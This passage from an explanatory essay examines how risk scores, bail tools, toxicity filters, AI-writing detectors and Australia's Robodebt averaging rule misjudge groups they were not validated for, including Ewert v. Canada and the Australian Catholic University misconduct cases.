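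Here p is the chance of another sexual offence. B₀ sets the rate at a score of 2, the median for men convicted of these offences in Canada, and B₁ sets how steeply the risk rises with each point. In the five-year norms for men preselected as high-risk or high-need, B₀ is −2.06 and B₁ is 0.25. These values give a risk of 11% at a score of 2 and 26% at a score of 6. The *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) also provides norms from "routine" samples, so the assessor has to decide which reference group a man belongs to before quoting a percentage.

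Developers also choose the items and points using data from earlier offenders, most of them White. For people from another group, the points may rank them in the wrong order of risk, which lowers the AUROC. Or the order may be right but the predicted percentages wrong, which is poor calibration.

Concept shift can affect a single checklist item, such as age in Static-99R. The tool gives older men fewer points, and in the study by Lee and colleagues, age at release helped predict which White men reoffended (AUROC 0.62 for this item alone). Among Indigenous men, it was no better than guessing (0.51), but the tool still lowered the scores of older Indigenous men and raised those of younger ones.

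### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In April 2000 he complained that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, was assessing him with tools that nobody had validated for Indigenous prisoners. The Service acknowledged that it knew of no such research and said it would get an independent opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his grievance and told him it was reviewing its tools. Two courts then rejected his challenge as premature, partly because of that review. There is no evidence that the Service ever completed it.

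The dispute ended 18 years after the first complaint with the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). It concerned five tools:

- the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), designed to diagnose psychopathy but also used to predict reoffending
- the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, which estimate the risk of violent reoffending
- Static-99, the predecessor of Static-99R, with the same items but different points for age
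- the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender version (VRS-SO), used in connection with treatment

The trial judge found that scores from some of these tools had contributed to decisions about Ewert's security level, parole recommendations and requests for escorted absences. Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say how differently and thought the bias might be tolerable or profound. Hart discounted a 2013 study suggesting that the PCL-R predicted reoffending among Indigenous prisoners, partly because its sample was small. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid and unbiased, but the judge gave this testimony little weight.

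Nobody had shown that the scores were wrong, so the outcome depended on what Ewert had to prove. The corrections statute requires the Service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools were likely to give false results. Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges rejected that test. In their view, Ewert had to show only that the Service had failed to take reasonable steps. The Service had known of the concern for years and could have researched these tools, but had not. It had studied some of its other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners as a result.

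The government argued that the duty covered only record-keeping, and that actuarial scores cannot be "accurate" but only predict more or less well. The majority replied that, in that case, the Service must take steps to rely on scores that predict well. The two dissenting judges agreed with the government that the duty covered only record-keeping, and thought that a prisoner who objects to how the Service reaches a decision should ask a court to review that decision.

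All nine judges rejected Ewert's claims under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, Canada's constitutional bill of rights. Section 7 protects liberty and security of the person. To show that the practice was arbitrary or too broad under that section, Ewert had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk. A tool that predicts somewhat less accurately for them still has such a connection. His equality claim under section 15 failed because there was no evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The majority noted that a biased tool could also underestimate their risk, which would endanger the public.

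The Supreme Court of Canada declared that the Service had breached its duty, but it did not ban the five tools or decide whether any of them is biased. It left every past decision about Ewert standing and did not restore the trial judge's order against using the scores. If the Service wants to keep using the tools, it must at least research how they perform for Indigenous prisoners. What it has to do after that depends on the results.

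### The Correctional Service since the ruling

The Service has commissioned research but has produced no new tool. According to the *Annual Report 2023-24* of the Office of the Correctional Investigator, the ombudsman for federal prisoners, the Service signed an agreement with the University of Regina for a review of existing studies and for work with Indigenous communities on how to validate its tools. Outside experts finished the review. A group of Indigenous-led researchers also gave the Service a proposal for an Indigenous risk assessment tool, but the Service had no concrete plans to act on it.

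Six years after the ruling, the Service had still not responded to it publicly. It had no validated tool developed for or by Indigenous peoples, and no timetable for one. The Service blamed changes in the Regina research team and difficulties in working with communities. The ombudsman did not accept this as an excuse, because the Service had built tools from its own fieldwork before. The ombudsman's *2024-25 Departmental Results Report* still lists the placement of Indigenous prisoners at too high a security level among the office's concerns.

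### Weaker ranking and wrong rates

Lee and colleagues tested Static-99R and a related tool, Static-2002R, on Indigenous and White men from five Canadian samples. The authorities had classed all of the men as high-risk or high-need. The table gives the AUROC for sexual reoffending, with the number of men in brackets.

| | Indigenous men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Static-99R, 5 years | 0.61 (599) | 0.70 (1,375) |
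| Static-99R, 10 years | 0.66 (375) | 0.72 (848) |
| Static-2002R, 5 years | 0.56 (173) | 0.69 (620) |
| Static-2002R, 10 years | 0.61 (101) | 0.72 (416) |

Static-99R and Static-2002R both ranked White men more accurately than Indigenous men. For Indigenous men, Static-2002R's results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, although the samples were small. Public Safety Canada's summary of the study concludes that there is enough evidence to justify using Static-99R for Indigenous men, but not Static-2002R, and that Static-99R showed "no evidence of cultural bias".

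That last claim is too strong. The researchers based it partly on B₁, the rise in risk per point, which was lower for Indigenous men, though the difference was not statistically significant. Checking B₁ is sensible because the AUROC also falls when a group's scores are bunched together, as the Indigenous men's were in most of the samples. But the difference in B₁ only just missed significance, and the published confidence intervals suggest that the five-year gap in AUROC is probably not due to chance. Hanson, one of the three researchers, helped create the tool, although none of them earns royalties from it.

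The absolute rates follow a different pattern. The next table gives the five-year chance of a new sexual offence at two Static-99R scores. The figures for a score of 6 are calculated from the study's fitted curves.

| Static-99R score | Norms | Indigenous men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 10% | 6% |
| 6 | 26% | 20% | 17% |

At a score of 2, the norms were nearly right for Indigenous men but about double the observed rate for White men, even though the tool ranked White men better. A good AUROC therefore does not ensure that the percentage in an assessor's report is right. A table built from these White men alone would have given 6% for an Indigenous man with a score of 2, when the observed rate was 10%. Over ten years, the norms were too high for both groups. They gave 19% at a score of 2, but the observed rates were 12% for Indigenous men and 10% for White men. The difference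 for Indigenous men again narrowly missed statistical significance, so this result is only weak evidence that the norms fit them.

Which error matters more depends on the decision. A prison with 20 places in a treatment programme has to rank prisoners correctly by risk, and it can do that with a tool whose percentages are all too high. A parole board deciding whether one man is safe to release needs the percentage itself to be accurate.

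The two largest reviews cover only how well the tools rank people by risk. The Correctional Service commissioned one of them, *Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (Olver and colleagues, 2024), which combined 91 studies of 22 tools, covering 59,693 Indigenous people and 237,729 others, most of them White. Most tools predicted moderately well, but often significantly less well for Indigenous people, especially when they relied on fixed facts such as criminal history.

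The PCL-R and the VRS-SO, two of the tools Ewert had challenged, were among those that predicted best and differed least between groups. The weakest were the Static Factors Assessment and the Dynamic Factors Identification and Analysis–Revised, which the Correctional Service had developed itself and which were not part of Ewert's case. This suggests that the Service's own tools needed checking more urgently than some of those he challenged. It doesn't undermine the ruling, which was about the Service's failure to check.

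*Risk assessment and recidivism among Indigenous and non-Indigenous persons* (2025) reached a more favourable result from 45 studies of 86,409 people. The median correlation between score and reoffending was 0.28 for Indigenous people and 0.29 for others. If half of the people reoffend, these correlations correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.66 and 0.67. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because the later one covered only three families of tools. The psychopathy checklists, one of the three, had also done well in the 2024 review. The later review found some evidence that another, the Level of Service scales, predicted reoffending less well among Indigenous people.

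All these studies are limited because they count someone as a reoffender when the police or courts record a new offence. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that Indigenous people are more likely to be arrested and convicted. If the police watch one group more closely, they will record more reoffending in that group for the same behaviour. A score based on past convictions may then look accurate because the same policing affects both the score and the outcome. The dementia codes in the first section have a similar flaw.

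### The case for using the scores anyway

If prisons gave up these tools, staff would still have to decide who goes to maximum security and who gets parole. Lee and colleagues cite several reviews in which structured tools, particularly statistical ones, predicted reoffending better than unstructured professional judgement. Gutierrez, Helmus and Hanson, in *What We Know and Don't Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders*, find that the common scales predict reoffending among Indigenous offenders, though less accurately than among others. Even a scale with a poor AUROC of 0.61 may predict reoffending better than a psychologist's impression.

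The Canadian record gives this defence some support. The Service sets prisoners' security levels with the Custody Rating Scale, which staff can override. According to the ombudsman's report, a 2022 audit by Canada's Auditor General found that staff overrode the scale to place Indigenous prisoners at a higher security level more often than other prisoners, and to move them down to minimum security less often. Staff discretion therefore added to the disparity, and removing the scale would leave more to their discretion. Staff may sometimes have had good reasons that the scale does not account for, but the audit also found that the Service did not monitor whether they properly considered Indigenous prisoners' social history.

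The defence is weaker for a tool that nobody has tested on the group in question. Static-2002R, which measures much the same things as Static-99R, did not clearly predict better than chance among Indigenous men. A prison can't assume that a tool is better than judgement for a group just because similar tools are, or because the tool works for other people.

### Bail tools and "zombie predictions"

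American courts use similar checklists to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* lists the Ohio Risk Assessment System, the Public Safety Assessment and the revised Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument as the three most common. Many such tools have only five to ten items, so a county can cheaply adopt one built elsewhere.

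Even if the defendants resemble the reference group, the pretrial system may have changed. Koepke and Robinson point out in *Danger Ahead* that lawmakers in all fifty states had altered their pretrial systems within five years, while the tools still drew on records from before the reforms. They call the results "zombie predictions". They argue that reforms such as court reminders make people more likely to turn up in court, so a tool trained on older records overstates the risk that they won't.

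Suppose that 20% of released defendants with a certain score used to miss court, and that text reminders now prevent a quarter of these absences. The true rate is now 15%, but the tool still predicts 20%. This is concept shift, because defendants with the same information on file now have a different chance of missing court. A judge who releases only people with a predicted risk below 18% will detain defendants who now meet that standard. People in jail can't forget to come to court, so their cases will never produce the records needed to correct the tool. If reminders reduce everyone's risk by about the same proportion, the ranking of defendants will barely change, so checking the AUROC won't reveal the problem.

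This argument establishes the likely direction of the error but not its size, which depends on how much each reform helped. Comparing the overall share of missed hearings before and after a reform is not enough to measure it, because reforms also change who is released. For example, a county might release 800 low-risk defendants, of whom 10% miss court, and 200 high-risk defendants, of whom 30% do, so that 14% miss court overall. If the county then introduces reminders that cut both rates by a quarter and also releases 500 more high-risk defendants, the overall rate rises to 14.5%, even though both groups miss court less often. A fair test has to compare people with the same score before and after the reform.

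Static-99R is the nearest measured parallel to what Koepke and Robinson say about bail. When Lee and Hanson (2021) revised the tool's tables for routine samples in *Updated 5-Year and New 10-Year Sexual Recidivism Rate Norms for Static-99R*, they expected reoffending rates to vary between samples and the ranking of offenders to stay stable. The results for White men in the earlier study fit that expectation, since the tool ranked them fairly well but its norms predicted twice their observed reoffending rate at a score of 2. The earlier study can't show whether the norms were out of date or came from a different kind of offender, so it doesn't confirm the claim about bail, though it does show that a table of rates can be badly wrong for the majority group too.

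A county using a risk tool for bail would need to repeat the kind of research that the Supreme Court of Canada required of the Correctional Service. It could test the tool on its own defendants and find the percentages correct, but if it introduced text reminders of court dates the following year, more defendants might appear and the percentages could become wrong.

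## Text classifiers applied to unfamiliar language: toxicity filters and AI-writing detectors

People use text classifiers to infer, from the words of a message or essay alone, something the text doesn't state, such as whether the writer meant harm or whether a chatbot wrote it. Websites use toxicity filters to hide or delete abusive comments, and universities use AI-writing detectors to find students who handed in a chatbot's work. Toxicity filters rely heavily on words that are common in abuse, and many AI-writing detectors rely on how predictable the wording is. These cues can work well on the text that developers tested but fail for people who use the same words differently or write more plainly.

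### How a toxicity filter learns which words are abusive

Developers collect messages, pay people to label each one as offensive or harmless, and fit a model to the labels. The classifiers that Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained are typical of that period. A neural network turns the message into a list of numbers, h, and a final layer turns h into a probability for each label:

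p(label | message) ∝ exp(Wh + b)

Training fits W, b and the network to the human labels. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 training messages containing a certain word are labeled "offensive". The model can match most of these labels by giving that word a high weight, whatever the writers meant by it.

The training data made this more likely. One of the two collections that Sap and colleagues used contained 24,783 tweets, which earlier researchers had gathered starting from 1,000 entries in a database of hate speech terms. Annotators labelled 77% of the tweets offensive, 6% hate speech and 17% neither, so the collection contained few harmless uses of those terms for a model to learn from.

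### African American English

Many of those words are ordinary in African American English, a dialect spoken by many, but not all, Black Americans. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. Among tweets that the annotators had not labelled offensive, the model labelled as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. For a model trained on the other collection, of about 100,000 tweets, the corresponding rates of wrongly labelling tweets as abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%.

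The first model's overall accuracy did not reveal this, because it was higher for the African American English tweets (94.3%) than for the white-aligned tweets (87.5%). These figures are consistent only if the annotators labelled at least seven in eight of the African American English tweets offensive, so a model that flagged nearly all of them would usually have agreed with the labels.

The annotators' labels were part of the problem. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in. This lowered the share of ratings that called an African American English tweet offensive to someone from 42.5% to 33.1%. The 46.3% error rate may therefore be too low, because it counts the model as right whenever it repeated an annotator's mistake.

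This is concept shift, since the same words are associated with hostility in one community and friendliness in another. Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95%. The bias was not limited to the collections that Sap and colleagues chose. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found the bias in all of them.

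### Chess comments flagged as hate speech

A change of topic can cause the same kind of error. In June 2020 YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content and restored it within 24 hours. YouTube never gave a specific reason, but Radić suspected that talk of "black against white" had set off an automatic filter.

For *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (2020), Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh ran two hate speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels on YouTube. One classifier was trained on Twitter posts and the other on posts from a white supremacist forum. The researchers then read 1,000 of the flagged comments and found that 82.4% were not hate speech, 11.9% were, and the rest were unclear. One of the wrongly flagged comments began "White's attack on Black is brutal." The researchers think that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat"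 triggered the flags, but they did not test this by changing the words.

The 82.4% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false positive rate. The Twitter-trained classifier flagged 1.25% of the comments, or about 8,500. The researchers separately checked 100 of those and found that 87 were harmless, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.1%. As with the sepsis alerts, most flags were wrong because so few of the comments were harmful. Nobody can tell from the study whether YouTube's own filter made the same mistake, because the researchers didn't have access to it.

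### Commercial filters since then

The classifiers in these early studies are now out of date, but later products have similar faults. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw during 2024. A service's false positive rate depended heavily on the text. Jigsaw's Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless messages in a collection of long online comments, but 42.3% in a collection of short posts. On the short posts, the other four services ranged from 41.1% (OpenAI) to 76.8% (Google). In a third collection, partly machine-written and with few slurs, Perspective flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

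Many of the errors came from words that name a group of people. In the collection of short posts, annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences containing a neutral term for a minority as hate speech. A model trained on such text will treat the term itself as evidence of hate. Hartmann and colleagues checked this by swapping one group's name for another in otherwise identical sentences, and every service gave higher scores to sentences that mentioned LGBTQ people. In one test, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the statements were harmless.

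Dialect accounted for a smaller share of the errors. Two of the researchers read 928 false positives and attributed 1% to 7% of each service's errors to dialect, and 6% to 27% to neutral mentions of a group. These shares depend on what the collections contain, and the benchmark labels are imperfect. For each service, the researchers judged that 2% to 13% of the supposedly harmless statements were hateful.

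Dialect still affects the scores from at least one widely used open model, toxic-bert. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran it on 10,000 tweets in African American English, which received an average toxicity score of 0.28, and 10,000 in standard American English, which averaged 0.15. The model flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold except the two extremes, so a website could not remove the disparity by choosing a different threshold. But Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, and the two sets contained different messages, so some of the gap may come from what people were tweeting about.

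Jigsaw will close Perspective after December 31, 2026, and is offering users no help in moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone service of this kind. Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to Hartmann and colleagues, so its closure could affect many websites.

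### Language models as moderators

Many of the possible replacements are language models that apply a platform's policy, written in ordinary language, to each post. In principle, such a model can take the whole message into account, including whether the speaker is attacking a group or joking with friends. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are a good test of whether it does.

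In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems could tell reclaimed from derogatory uses of slurs. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the relevant community. Agreement with the community's majority, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been about 59% accurate. Only two systems exceeded that accuracy, and only when the prompt included definitions of both kinds of use. Agreement was worst for the n-word, where almost every system did worse than chance.

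One of the moderation systems, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur as harmful. Its developers built it mainly to check conversations between people and chatbots, but Chance and Chang gave it free-standing social media posts and counted a verdict of "harmful request" as a judgment that the slur was derogatory. The result is a reason for platforms to be cautious about using WildGuard as a comment filter, but it provides little evidence about how well the system checks chatbot conversations.

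Adding definitions to the instructions made GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 more accurate but Llama 3 less accurate. A written policy always leaves some terms for the model to interpret, which is also true when agencies prompt models to sort grants. Chance and Chang also told ShieldGemma, a moderation model, that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They say the instruction lowered scores generally without helping the model tell the two apart. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests some improvement, but a platform that made this change would probably also miss more real abuse.

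GPT-4o and the other models in this test date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better. But Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found that greater capability does not help in every language. They tested five open systems, ranging from a simple word list to two current moderation models, on harmful messages and similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system distinguished harmful from harmless messages less well than a native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

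Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters should classify messages by what they do instead of which words they contain. For example, "don't tell your mum about our chats" is harmless from an older brother planning a surprise present and alarming from an unknown adult. No list of abusive words would flag this message, and a filter that sees only the message can't tell the two cases apart. Their account of the problem is persuasive, but nobody has yet tested their remedy across languages. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells online safety software.

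Dialect also affects emotion detection, a task close to moderation. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the most accurate classifiers, some of them based on GPT models, wrongly detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often, in tweets with many features of African American English.

### Predictable wording as a sign of AI

AI-writing detectors have a different surface cue. Many of them pass an essay through a language model and measure how well the model could have predicted each word from the words before it. The usual measure is **perplexity**. For a text of n words, w₁ to wₙ,

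perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

A text has a perplexity of 20 if a language model gave each word a 1 in 20 chance. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text has low perplexity, and a simple detector flags anything below a threshold. But people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which also lowers the perplexity of their text.

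Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven public detectors on 91 human-written practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated and 5.19% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays. All seven flagged 18 of them, and these had lower perplexity than the rest.

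The two groups of writers differ in age, task and topic as well as first language, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that predictable wording caused the flags. Liang and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged fell to 11.77%, even though a chatbot had helped to write them. They also asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays, and the share flagged rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. This second result is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays and so the detectors were not entirely wrong to flag them.

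Liang and colleagues also compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a machine learning conference whose deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release. Authors based in countries where English is not the native language wrote more predictable abstracts, so the pattern extends beyond language learners' exam essays. The study did not measure how many of those abstracts a detector would flag.

### Why later tests disagree

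Some later tests found almost no false positives among second-language writers. The detector company Pangram, which has an obvious interest in the results, reports in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) that its product flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, and credits the mix of texts in its training set. Since the essays are the same, the improvement over 2023 must come from the detector or its threshold. But the essays had been public since the original study, so a vendor could have tuned its product to them. Pangram's results on other essays are more convincing. It reports no false positives among 3,907 essays by school students learning English and a rate of 0.09%, or about five essays, among 5,600 by undergraduates at Asian universities.

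*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), an independent comparison of 13 public detectors, also found very large differences between them. The detectors were run on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing service. The table shows the share of manuscripts that each of six detectors flagged before and after a native speaker edited the text. It includes only manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which almost certainly had human authors.

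| Detector | Main method | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability of each word | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | Trained on human and AI text | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Compares probabilities from language models | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Trained on human and AI text | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | Combines likelihood and rank of each word | 0.2% | 0.3% |
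| Binoculars | Compares two language models' predictions | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Log-rank and Binoculars both start from word probabilities, but Log-rank flagged every original manuscript and Binoculars flagged almost none. This suggests that results depend heavily on how a detector adjusts for text that anyone would find predictable. Training data also matter, since RoBERTa and MAGE both learned from labelled examples but had very different flagging rates. Because the test contained no AI-written text, a low flagging rate doesn't show that a detector can catch such text.

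After a native speaker edited a manuscript, MAGE was less likely to flag it as AI-written, but Fast-DetectGPT was more likely to, so sounding native does not protect a writer from every detector. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers, so they measured false positives only among second-language writers and could not compare the two groups. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the data.

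Detectors' results also depend on the kind of writing and its language. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write college admission essays, the best detectors caught all of them, but no detector caught more than 68% of the scientific abstracts it wrote, which were slightly less predictable. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) repeated the comparison of native and non-native speakers in Czech and found that non-native speakers' essays were on average harder to predict, the reverse of the English result. A detector that flags text with low perplexity might therefore wrongly flag native speakers of Czech more often than learners.

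A detector's false positive rate depends on what counts as a flag, even when the essays are the same. An updated version of GPTZero, one of the seven detectors from 2023, wrongly flagged seven of the 91 TOEFL essays in Pangram's report (7.7%), but only one (1.1%) if the label "possible AI content" did not count. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found the same effect in application essays from before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero rarely labeled these essays "AI", but its false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence.

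The 2023 finding holds for the detectors of that time and probably for some still in use, but not for all detectors. A university can check its own detector more easily than a prison can check a risk score, because it can run the detector on essays students submitted before ChatGPT existed. It would need to report the results separately for second-language writers and flag essays by the same rule its staff will use.

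### A 1% false positive rate on 20,000 essays

Suppose that students at a university submit 20,000 essays in a term, each by a different student, and all of them are honest. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag

20,000 × 0.01 = 200 students

If a tenth of the students had used AI, 18,000 essays would be honest and the detector would wrongly flag 180 of them. At the 0.09% false positive rate that Pangram reports for Asian undergraduates, a detector would wrongly flag 18 of 20,000 honest essays. At the 61.22% average from 2023, it would wrongly flag more than 12,000.

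An average false-positive rate of 1% can also hide a large gap between groups. If 4,000 of the 20,000 honest students write in a second language, the detector could flag 4% of them (160 students) and only 0.25% of the other 16,000 (40 students), and the overall rate would still be 1%. A second-language writer would then be 16 times as likely to face an accusation. The same students would probably be at risk again the next term, because the way a student writes doesn't change much from one essay to another.

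### Misconduct cases at Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University used the AI detector in Turnitin, a program that many universities already had for finding plagiarism. Turnitin added the detector in 2023. Turnitin warns on its website that the detector can misidentify human writing and that a university should not penalise a student on this evidence alone.

In 2024 the university registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct, about 90% related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university called these figures "substantially overstated" but published no others. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, which would be about 1,500 cases if the documents are right, including some that did not involve AI. The university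 would not disclose how many students it had wrongly accused. The number of dismissals is a poor estimate of this, since the university may have dropped cases against students who did use AI or upheld cases against students who did not.

Australian Catholic University's official rules were stricter than the practice that students described. In 2024 it told staff that they could not refer a student based on the Turnitin indicator alone, and that it would dismiss cases with no other signs of AI use. The university says it dismissed such cases immediately, but emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicate that it regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. One paramedic student, whose essay Turnitin had scored as 84% AI-written, asked for further evidence and received the same essay without the highlighting.

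Students had to show that they had done their own work. Integrity officers asked some of them for handwritten notes and internet search histories. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, with "results withheld" on her transcript while she applied for graduate jobs. She did not get one and believes the transcript was part of the reason.

The case Bergin reported shows a university using a score for a purpose its maker had warned against. It is not evidence of bias against people writing in a second language, because Bergin does not report how many of the accused students were doing so, and neither Liang and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested Turnitin. According to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*, the ombudsman for students criticised a British university that had found an international student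 guilty after a Turnitin flag. The university had not considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

Australian Catholic University stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. Internal documents indicate that the university had known of problems for more than a year. It has since stopped asking for search histories, says it has improved its handling of cases, and has introduced training for staff and students in the ethical use of AI. Accusations have continued, and in September 2025 a student complained online of being accused of using AI to write down a patient's heart rate.

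## Income averaging as a debt rule: Australia's Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government told about 433,000 people who had received welfare benefits that they owed it money. Anyone who disagreed had to show why, much as students at Australian Catholic University had to prove that they had written their own essays. The scheme used a rule written by officials, not a trained model. The rule spread a person's yearly earnings evenly over the year and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. The failure has the same form as the earlier ones because the rule works for people with steady pay, and the government applied it without checking whether people's pay was steady.

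Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little or nothing. Employers, however, report wages to the Australian Taxation Office for a longer period, which can be the whole financial year. An annual total is enough to work out income tax, but the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, reused the totals to judge fortnightly entitlements, much as US officials have reused a benefits database to check voters' citizenship.

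### From data match to debt notice

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reconstructed how the scheme worked. Its overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces, describes roughly these steps:

1. A computer compared the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office with those the recipient had declared to Centrelink.
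2. If the two differed, the department wrote to the recipient, who had to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure.
3. If the recipient confirmed the figure, did not reply or could not document a different one, the computer divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. For a full year, that meant 26 fortnights.
4. For each fortnight on benefit, the computer worked out how much the person should have received with the averaged income. It counted anything above that as an overpayment.
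5. The department issued a debt notice, could add a 10% penalty, and began collecting.

Many people had no real chance to stop the process at the second step. The department wrote to former recipients at addresses that were often years old, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. It left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would reply online. It asked for evidence of earnings up to five years back, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's figure because it was correct for the year, but were not warned that the computer would average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

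### The checks that staff used to make

Human Services had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only prompted a person to look at the file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their actual earnings, which served as a check that averaging was suitable for that person.

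Robodebt removed the officer's review, the enquiry to the employer and the need for agreement. The plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

The larger caseload also changed the mix of cases. Officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files for each of those years, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. The remaining discrepancies were therefore likely to contain fewer large debts, yet the scheme pursued them with less checking by officers.

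Staff were involved in later versions of the scheme but had little discretion. Victoria Legal Aid's *Statement of agreed facts*, from a court challenge, quotes the department's instructions for early 2018, which required the compliance officer to apply the tax data if a former recipient had neither supplied the information nor made contact within 28 days of the first letter.

### A false debt from correct records

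Suppose that a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$150. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13. She earns nothing in that time and correctly declares nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which is also correct. Averaging assigns her A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight, so for each fortnight on benefit the rule gives an overpayment of

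(1,000 − 150) × 0.50 = A$425

and over 13 fortnights a debt of 13 × 425 = A$5,525. With the 10% penalty she would owe A$6,077.50, although she was entitled to every payment.

Other people could have the same records. Each person in this table earned A$26,000 in the year, spent 13 fortnights on benefit and declared no income in those fortnights.

| | Earnings per fortnight on benefit | Earnings per fortnight off benefit | True overpayment | Debt under averaging |
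|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked only when off benefit | A$0 | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| Worked steadily all year | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| Worked only while on benefit | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$7,800 | A$5,525 |

The rule calculates the correct debt for the second person, who hid a steady wage. It gives the first person a false debt and the third a debt that is too small, since someone earning A$2,000 a fortnight should have received no benefit. No change to the arithmetic could tell the three apart, because the annual total and the declarations don't contain the information that distinguishes them.

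To put this generally, let A be a person's annual earnings, yᵢ the true earnings in benefit fortnight i, and r(y) the amount by which earnings of y reduce the benefit. The error in the debt is then

Σ [r(A/26) − r(yᵢ)]

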